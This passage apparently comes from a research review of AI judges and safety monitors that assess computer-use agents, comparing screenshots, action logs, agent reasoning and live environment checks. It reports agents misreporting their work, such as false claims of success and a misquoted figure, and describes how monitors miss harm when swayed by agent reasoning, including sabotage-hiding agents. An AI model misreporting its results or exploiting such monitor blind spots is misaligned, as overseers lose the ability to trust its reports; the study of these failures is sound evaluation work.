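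Sun and colleagues found that in two-thirds of the judges' errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. This was the most common error for every judge. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall and about two to one among the strongest judges. On OSReward-Hard, a set of 284 runs, most of which the human labelers had disagreed about, the average judge scored 52%. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.7%, the same as a judge that rejected every run.

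They attribute this to judges relying on the agent's own account, so a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success passes. This can be true even though the agent's account was the judge's most valuable input in the ablation. Trusting the account helps on average because it is honest in most runs, but does harm in the runs where it is false. The earlier calculation with "done" is an extreme case.

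But the published averages can't confirm the explanation. Suppose that 40% of the runs are false successes. Removing the text might make a judge 12 points more accurate on those and 20 points less accurate on the rest, which gives the observed loss:

$$0.4 \times 12 - 0.6 \times 20 = -7.2.$$

Or it might lower the scores on both by 7.2 points. That is quite possible, because the text includes the action log, and a log without a checkout step is some of the best evidence that nothing was bought.

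A judge may also be lenient because its input lacks the evidence of failure. *WindowsWorld* (2026) found that its judge wrongly accepted steps when the history looked successful and another window covered the result. In a separate test on existing desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues' judges accepted 20% of failures in shorter runs and 37% in runs of more than 16 steps. They attributed the higher rate to the last five screenshots not being enough to confirm a long task. A judge in this position has little to go on except the agent's own account. Telling it to trust the agent less might only make it reject more successes as well as more failures. Letting it inspect the finished environment would supply the missing evidence, and doing so raised F1 by an average of 0.13 in *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

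One result does favor the original explanation, that judges read mostly text. On OSReward-Hard, judges caught planning failures, which are visible in the agent's text, more often than failures that could be recognized only by reading the screen. But this may just be because reading screens is harder.

### An ablation on false successes

To test the explanation, researchers would need to change only the agent's claim of success, leaving the actions and screenshots the same. They could take failed runs in which the agent reports success, along with true successes of similar length on similar tasks. They could then give a judge three versions of each run: the original, one with the claim deleted, and one with the claim replaced by a neutral line such as "I have stopped here".

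Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning, but this doesn't remove every claim of success. On Ubuntu, their agents end a successful run with a command called "done", which stays in the action log. A proper test would also have to rename that command.

The test needs true successes because, without them, a judge that had only become stricter would look like one that had stopped being fooled. The table shows two invented outcomes that would look identical if the test included only false successes.

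| Version of the run | False successes accepted | True successes accepted | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 40% | 92% | 1.66 |
| Neutral line, if the claim was misleading the judge | 20% | 90% | 2.12 |
| Neutral line, if the judge only became stricter | 20% | 79% | 1.66 |

In the second row, the claim specifically harmed the judge's performance, so hiding it would help. In the third row, changing the cutoff would help as much as hiding the claim.

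This test should also include the missing condition without screenshots. If a judge accepts just as many false successes without them, the screenshots weren't helping it on those runs. If it accepts many more, the screenshots were already helping it reject false successes, and the remaining errors are more likely to be ones where the screen shows too little.

Existing data would be enough to start. OSReward-Hard has 198 failed runs, many of them false successes. If a neutral line changed 40 of those verdicts, 30 toward rejection and 10 toward acceptance, the difference would be about three standard errors. The judge should evaluate each version several times so that resampling variation isn't mistaken for an effect. Because OSReward-Hard has only 86 successes, part of the comparison group would have to come from the full set.

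### Training a judge to be less trusting

Sun and colleagues trained a judge, OS-Shepherd, to avoid the error, though they did not run this test. They built the smaller of its two versions from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, and trained it on about 97,000 examples of reasoned verdicts. They then gave it a short round of reinforcement learning on about 3,000 runs, most of them false successes that the model judged correctly only some of the time.

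| Judge | Successes accepted, full set | Failures caught, full set | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |

On the full set, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%. On the hard set, the judge caught four times as many failures but also rejected a third of the true successes, so the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes rose by only six points, from 55.9% to 61.9%. Sun and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning changed where the judge errs, not how often. A stricter judge may still be useful for filtering training data, and this one costs about a thirtieth as much to run as GPT-5.5.

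The training labels come from other AI judges, and a run entered the collection only if nearly all the strong judges agreed about it. This filter removes runs on which judges differ, but it can't remove a false success that fools all of them, a weakness that is hard to avoid. Sun and colleagues' own results show that judges often fail on the same runs.

### Newer tests on phones and on failed runs

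Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 labeled runs by phone agents and built a simple judge whose inputs they could switch on and off. The judge always had the action log. In one test, they also gave it three full-size screenshots and then added the tree of screen elements, the agent's reasoning, or both.

| Added to the screenshots | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5 mini |
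|---|---|---|
| Tree | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Reasoning | 84.0% | 88.9% |
| Both | 84.3% | 90.1% |

They report that adding only the reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's score by about 1.6 points, which implies a score of about 87.3% with screenshots alone. Adding the tree without the reasoning lowered the score by 0.4 points, but adding it with the reasoning raised the score by 1.2. These differences amount to about 4 and 11 runs, so neither is reliable. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the tree changed the score by at most 0.3 points. Any tree penalty like the one in AgentRewardBench is too small to see here.

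Another of their comparisons doesn't isolate the tree's effect, although it appears to show more harm from the tree. The simple judge, given the action log and only the final screenshot, beat a different design that reads the same screenshot and its tree by 1.7 to 7.4 points across four models. But the second design doesn't get the action log and has different instructions, and either difference could contribute to the gap.

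How the judge's image budget was divided among screenshots mattered more. With the total number of pixels held constant, 12 and 48 screenshots gave similar accuracy, while 192 tiny ones gave accuracy about three to four points lower than 48. Going from one screenshot to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. This differs somewhat from OSReward, where accuracy stayed flat as screenshots were added, perhaps because these 48 were spread over the whole run, while OSReward added more from the end.

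No group has run the same judge with and without screenshots on these phone tasks. The closest comparison is between the simple screenshot judge and a judge that reads the actions and trees as text. The text judge was 1.0 to 7.0 points less accurate across five models, which suggests that screenshots help, although the two judges also have different instructions.

The clearest sign that images can harm a recent model's judgment comes from a related task, diagnosing failed runs. *Fine-MFA* (2026) gave Sol, an OpenAI model, records of 270 failed runs and asked it to identify the stage at which each run went wrong and the main cause. Removing every image raised Sol's accuracy on the stage from 52.8% to 63.2% in the 125 runs that the researchers had classified as answerable from text alone, but lowered it from 53.1% to 48.3% in the other 145.

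The gain is 13 runs, which would be about two standard errors even if 40 answers had changed between right and wrong. But on the same 125 runs, accuracy on the cause fell from 29.6% to 24.8% without the images. The unneeded images therefore seem to have interfered with one question and perhaps helped a little with the other. The studies of irrelevant images would predict this pattern, and here it appears in a much stronger model. However, this test covers diagnosing known failures, not deciding whether a run failed.

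### Monitors that look for harm

The evidence on safety monitors is weaker, mainly because the published tests measure how often a monitor raises an alarm, not how often it is right.

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 492 risky tasks, such as handling a phishing email or running a destructive command. A judge based on GPT-4o read the agents' responses and decided whether the agents intended to do the risky thing. An appendix compares the judge's verdicts with and without screenshots, for two agents and three versions of the judge's prompt. In each of the six comparisons, the screenshots changed the share of runs judged unsafe by at most 1.5 percentage points, averaged over 13 kinds of risk.

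The average hides large shifts in opposite directions. With one prompt, the judge called 63.6% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's office software runs unsafe when it had no screenshots and 100% when it did. With another prompt, the share of runs on fake login pages that it called unsafe fell from 62.1% without screenshots to 34.5% with them. Yang and colleagues suggest that office programs are too complex to follow from text, and that the judge needs screenshots to see whether the agent is about to type into a login form.

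Both effects depended on the prompt. With the other two prompts, that agent's results did not change in either category. The samples were also small, with only 22 office tasks and 33 login tasks. Elsewhere the unsafe rate was often above 90%, partly because a single flagged step marked the whole run as unsafe, so the screenshots could not raise it much. Without human labels for the same runs, we can't tell which set of verdicts was better.

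In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested monitors with and without access to the agent's reasoning. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 harmful tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as disabling a firewall or planting a backdoor. Four monitors read the runs of nine agents. In the revised version of the study, the monitors caught an average of 77% of the harmful tasks when they could read the reasoning and 65% when they saw only the commands.

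That gap is inflated partly because monitors that got the reasoning also got the user's instruction, which often reveals the harmful intent. One task asks the agent to move image files "stealthily" for later theft, but the commands alone look like routine file organization.

The two figures also cover different runs. When an agent refused at once, there were no commands to read, so Tian and colleagues left those runs out of the commands-only score but kept them in the other. Three of the nine agents refused almost nothing, so their two scores are nearly comparable. For those three, adding reasoning and instruction together raised the score by only about 2.5 points on average, and for one of them, Mistral Large 2, all four monitors did slightly worse with both added.

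Access to an agent's reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm it would otherwise catch. In one run, an agent told to overheat a processor installed a stress-testing program, ran it and shut the machine down. A monitor that saw only the commands flagged them as harmful. When it also saw the agent's reasoning, it classified the run as a legitimate test.

Every task in the score was harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have caught 100%. Part of the gain from reasoning could therefore come from a lower cutoff for flagging, as with the loops in AgentRewardBench, and checking this would require a matching set of harmless runs. The agents were following a user's harmful instructions and had no reason to hide their actions from the monitor. For agents that do try to hide sabotage, *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that text monitors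 often did better with less information.

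## Judge designs that select, separate or check their inputs

Removing a channel prevents the harm it causes but also discards any useful information it carries. Most developers of judges have tried less drastic designs. Some judges read only the relevant screenshots, some keep the agent's claims separate from the evidence for them, and some inspect the environment themselves. Prompts and extra training can also help, as they did with the general judges described earlier, but the designs in this section change what the judge reads and when.

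### Reading only the relevant screenshots

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes WebJudge, a judge that filters its screenshots. A model first lists the requirements stated in the task, such as a price limit or a sort order. It then describes each screenshot separately and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. A model reaches the verdict using the task, the requirements, the action log and the screenshots that scored 3 or more. WebJudge does not use the agent's final message, because some agents don't write one and the messages often contain false claims.

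The test set was Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labeled each run. The table shows how often three judges, all running on OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with the human labels for five agents.

| Agent | Last screenshot only | All screenshots | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 85.7% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| Browser Use | 86.0% | 79.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
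| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 68.0% | 74.3% | 82.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | 73.3% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| Average | 79.5% | 78.7% | 85.7% |

WebJudge beat the last-screenshot judge by 10 to 14 points on the last two agents but by about 1 to 3 points on the others. Operator's runs often had more than 100 screenshots, and the last one is unlikely to show whether the agent met every requirement.

The comparison with the all-screenshots judge doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because that judge reads the agent's closing message, while WebJudge gets the action log instead. Xue and colleagues attribute much of the all-screenshots judge's low agreement to false closing messages. In one run, the agent listed cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, but the cars were in Wisconsin and California. Some of WebJudge's seven-point advantage could therefore come from leaving out the message or adding the log.

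On AgentRewardBench, WebJudge with GPT-4o had a precision of 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for the same model reading the final accessibility tree. With o4-mini, WebJudge's precision rose to 82.0%, but its recall was only 47.8%, which means that much of the gain came from labeling fewer runs successful.

WebJudge needs a model call for every screenshot, which is expensive on long runs. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score the screenshots instead, so each run needs only two calls to the larger model. Agreement with people rose slightly, to 87.0%.

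A filter like this can also discard evidence the judge needs. WebJudge scores each screenshot by whether it shows steps needed for the task, so a page on which the agent accidentally added a warranty might get a low score and be discarded.

### Keeping claims apart from evidence

The Universal Verifier, the judge presented in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), starts by having a model write a rubric from the task alone, without access to the run. In early versions, one call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met. The criteria must not overlap, so that the agent doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. For example, one agent was asked for the net worth of the band member with the longest last name and picked the wrong person. It lost points for the choice, but not for then reporting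 that person's net worth.

A model scores every screenshot against every criterion, and the judge keeps the few most relevant to each. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the judge kept 10 screenshots and made 65 model calls.

The judge then scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's actions and text alone and once with the screenshots. The developers found that a model that sees the screenshots may use them to fill in claims the agent had no basis for. A difference between the two scores points to such a claim, and the judge gives the screenshots precedence over what the agent wrote. In one run, the agent opened a paper reporting a 2.8% improvement and told the user the improvement was 6.2%.

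Unsupported claims and conclusions drawn from too little evidence also count against the agent. For example, an agent fails if it names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the two divisions. A final pass checks for side effects that no one would think to put in a rubric. It found that one agent, which was supposed to compare shipping costs for a car part, had also added the part to the cart.

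The developers tested the judge on CUAVerifierBench, which consists of two sets of labeled runs by a small web agent, Fara-7B. The table shows results on the first set, which has 140 runs.

| Judge | Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 67% |
| All screenshots | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 70% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 72% |
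| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 64% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 81% |

When all three designs used the same model, the Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures and also rejected fewer successes, so it was not just stricter. Giving WebJudge the newer model, by contrast, mostly made it stricter. The model still matters a great deal, since the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of failures when it ran entirely on GPT-4o.

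The 1% is probably optimistic, because the developers used these 140 runs to refine the design over 32 rounds of experiments. On the second set, 106 runs from Online-Mind2Web labeled by outside annotators, the judge accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. But the annotators gave those labels after reading the judge's verdict and reasoning. Against the labels they gave beforehand, the judge accepted 5% of failures and rejected 62% of successes.

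Annotators changed 34 individual judgments, 31 of them from success to failure in line with the judge. Some were real corrections; one annotator reported missing a cheaper car that was visible in the search results. Others may have been deference to a detailed explanation, and the study can't separate the two. The judge clearly accepts few failures, but it could be rejecting anywhere from a third to nearly two-thirds of successes. That may be acceptable for filtering training data, but not for measuring how good an agent is.

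It is also unclear how much the separation itself contributes. The developers estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half the improvement in agreement, and their ablations change the model but not the scoring steps.

### Judges that inspect the environment

A recording of an agent's work doesn't always show whether the task succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on Do Not Disturb on a Linux desktop. It opened the menu and clicked the switch, but the menu closed, so the last screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. A judge with access to the computer reopened the menu and saw that the switch was still off.

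That judge, VAGEN, starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather. A model summarizes what the agent saw and did, leaving out the agent's plans and intentions. The judge reads this summary with the final screenshot and stops if they are enough to reach a verdict. Otherwise it chooses earlier screenshots to look at, and only then inspects the computer by running commands or using the mouse and keyboard.

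Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, using runs by a strong agent and a weak one. Every judge used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives accuracy against human-corrected labels.

| Judge | Runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15 screenshots (ZeroGUI) | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| Last 15 screenshots and the agent's text | 84.7% | 85.3% |
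| ProRe, an earlier judge that inspects the environment | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% |

With the agent's text added to the screenshots, the judge got four more verdicts right on the strong agent's runs and five fewer right on the weak agent's. Either change could be due to chance, but we would expect this pattern if weaker agents misreport more often. The increase from 84.7% to 92.9% is about 30 verdicts, which is hard to attribute to chance.

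Most of VAGEN's advantage came from access to the computer. In ablations scored against the official checks, removing that access lowered its accuracy on the strong agent's runs from 83.1% to 78.5%, close to ZeroGUI's 77.2%. These scores are lower than those in the table partly because the official checks had wrongly failed 34 of the runs.

AJ-Bench compares the same model with and without tools on 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office programs. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. The best model without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1%. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on one set of database tasks.

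A judge that inspects the environment still has to select its inputs. Shi and colleagues gave such judges live screenshots, the live accessibility tree or both. Both together worked best for Excel, screenshots alone worked best for Word, and the tree alone did about as well as both for PowerPoint. They suggest that mixed inputs can distract a judge. However, there were only 24 Word runs, so a single verdict changes accuracy by about four percentage points.

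Tools can even make a small model a less accurate judge. In tests of VeriCUA (October 2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues ran VAGEN's design on a 4-billion-parameter model. This judge agreed with the official checks on 65.3% of OSWorld runs, while ZeroGUI, which does not interact with the computer, reached 71.5% with the same model. ZeroGUI's score benefited from a majority vote over four tries, but the results show no gain from inspecting the computer.

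VeriCUA trains the judge to decide what to check and when to stop. The judge lists conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A separate model, the probe, then operates the software to settle the unresolved ones, in at most two rounds. During training, the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one are both larger if the judge didn't use the probe.

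The trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the official checks on 74.1% of 414 OSWorld runs without probing and on 82.0% with probing. An untrained GPT-5.4 in the same setup scored about the same on OSWorld (81.9%), but on phone tasks it scored 64.0%, compared with 77.5% for VeriCUA.

One task was to disable the Presenter Console in a presentation program. The trained judge gave the probe the setting's menu location, and the probe found the setting in two steps. A prompted judge gave the probe only the condition to check, and the probe stopped after nine steps without finding the setting.

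### Why fresh evidence helps, and what it costs

A judge risks counting the same evidence more than once in anything the agent writes. Suppose the agent's plan, reasoning and closing message all express the same belief that a click worked, and that this belief has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of success. If the odds of success start out even, the judge should raise them to 3 to 1, but a judge that treats the three statements as independent will raise them to 27 to 1.

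The settings menu can also mislead a judge, but its errors don't depend on what the agent believed. If it shows the wrong state 2% of the time, a menu that shows the switch off cuts the odds of success by a factor of 49. The judge that counted correctly then estimates a 6% chance of success and the one that overcounted estimates 36%, so both reject the run. Strong new evidence can therefore correct the verdict of a judge that weights its other inputs badly.

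The new evidence is not completely independent, because the judge relies partly on the agent's account to decide where to look. A judge and an agent built on the same model might also misunderstand a task in the same way. VAGEN's results showed no sign of this, as Claude judged its own runs about as accurately as the other agent's.

Inspection takes time. Cui and colleagues report that VAGEN took an average of 17 steps on the strong agent's runs, compared with 6 without access to the computer. It also wrote about 50% more text than ZeroGUI, although it read slightly fewer screenshots.

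Access to the computer's final state is often a bigger problem. Someone has to preserve that state until the judge is done, and saving a copy of a virtual machine takes time and storage. Repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the same state, particularly if there were unsaved edits or open dialogs, so the judge can't check most old recordings this way. The judge would also need to log in to the user's account to check a real purchase.

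A judge that can run commands can also change what it is inspecting, for example by mistakenly deleting a file or changing a setting. VeriCUA's training therefore allows only one verification attempt per final state. When Cui and colleagues had VAGEN check the same state repeatedly, they instructed it only to read and used a second model to check for violations. They recommend running such judges in isolated environments with limited permissions.

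These drawbacks can be worth accepting if the verdicts are used for training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% after reinforcement learning with VAGEN's verdicts as rewards, and to 30.5% with ProRe's.

### Auditing a judge's channels

A developer who can't give the judge live access can still check whether it weights its existing channels sensibly. The audit below is an inference from cue combination theory. These studies didn't test it, and all its numbers are invented.

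For example, a developer might have 400 labeled runs, 200 successful and 200 failed. The agent claimed success in 120 of the failures. The developer runs the judge on each run three times: with only the screenshots, with only the agent's words, and with both. The table shows how often the two single-channel verdicts agree.

| Screenshots alone | Agent's words alone | Successes (200) | False successes (120) | Other failures (80) |
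|---|---|---|---|---|
| success | success | 158 | 28 | 2 |
| success | fail | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| fail | success | 26 | 74 | 2 |
| fail | fail | 4 | 16 | 62 |

The next step is to weight each verdict. When the judge uses the screenshots, it returns "success" for 85% of successes and 23% of failures, a likelihood ratio of 3.7. When it uses the agent's words, it does so for 92% of successes and 53% of failures, a ratio of 1.7. A "fail" has a ratio of about 0.2 from either source, so it is about equally strong evidence of failure whether it comes from the agent's words or the screenshots.

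The developer then checks whether the errors coincide. The judge mistakes 46 failures for successes from the screenshots and 106 from the words. If these errors were independent, it would make both on about 24 failures ($46 \times 106 / 200$), but it makes both on 30. Two "success" verdicts together therefore have a ratio of $158/30 = 5.3$, not the 6.4 from multiplying the separate ratios.

When successes and failures are equally common, the best rule accepts a run if the combined ratio is above 1, which happens here only when both verdicts are "success". When the screenshots indicate failure and the words indicate success, the ratio is $26/76 = 0.34$, so the words should never overrule the screenshots.

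The last step is to compare this rule with the judge that reads both channels at once. Suppose the joint judge accepts 174 successes, 73 false successes and 3 other failures.

| Judge | Ordinary runs judged correctly (280) | False successes caught (120) | Accuracy on all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots alone | 84% | 75% | 81% |
| Separate verdicts, weighted | 84% | 77% | 82% |
| Both channels at once | 90% | 39% | 74.5% |

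The joint judge looks best on ordinary runs, meaning all runs except the false successes. It loses overall because it accepts too many false claims. If the ordinary runs stayed the same, it would beat the weighted rule only when fewer than one run in eight was a false success. A developer who tested the judges mainly on honest agents would therefore choose the wrong one.

In the audit, the joint judge gets 26 more runs wrong than the judge with screenshots alone. If the two disagree on 90 runs, the standard error of that difference is about 9.5, so the harm is probably real. The weighted rule beats screenshots alone by only four runs, with a standard error of about five. The developer therefore has good evidence that the joint judge misuses the agent's words, but not that adding them correctly helps enough to justify the extra work. The rule also needs testing on new runs, because the developer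 chose it to fit these ones.

Combining separate verdicts can miss conflicts between channels. Neither single-channel judge can detect that the price in the closing message differs from the price on the page. The Universal Verifier still makes that comparison because it checks each claim against the screenshots.

### The case for keeping redundant channels

After an audit like this, a developer might drop a channel because it lowers average accuracy. That can be a mistake if the channel is the only one that shows a rare but serious failure.

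Suppose that in five of every 1,000 runs the agent deletes a file it should have kept, and only the action log shows it. With the log, the judge catches all five but gets ten other verdicts wrong because the log distracts it. Dropping the log would raise accuracy by half a percentage point. But if missing a deletion is more than twice as bad as an ordinary wrong verdict, the log is worth keeping. The audit might not reveal this, because a random sample of 400 runs has a 13% chance of containing no such deletions.

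VAGEN's ablations provide some evidence that a seemingly redundant channel can improve a judge's accuracy. When Cui and colleagues removed VAGEN's ability to look up earlier screenshots, its accuracy on the strong agent's runs fell from 83.1% to 80.5%, even though it could still inspect the computer. Earlier screenshots can show things that have since disappeared from the environment.

Extra channels also serve as backups when one is missing, as the accessibility tree was in many of the phone apps mentioned earlier. They probably make a judge harder to fool too, because an agent trained against a judge that reads just the final screenshot only has to learn to make that screenshot look right.

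A judge can use a channel without mixing it into every verdict. It could read the action log in a separate pass to answer one narrow question, such as whether the agent deleted anything it wasn't asked to. That pass could send a run to a person or a live check, but could never change a verdict from failure to success. False alarms would add to the review work. If five of 1,000 runs contained such deletions, and the pass caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, someone would have to review about 15 runs to find the five.
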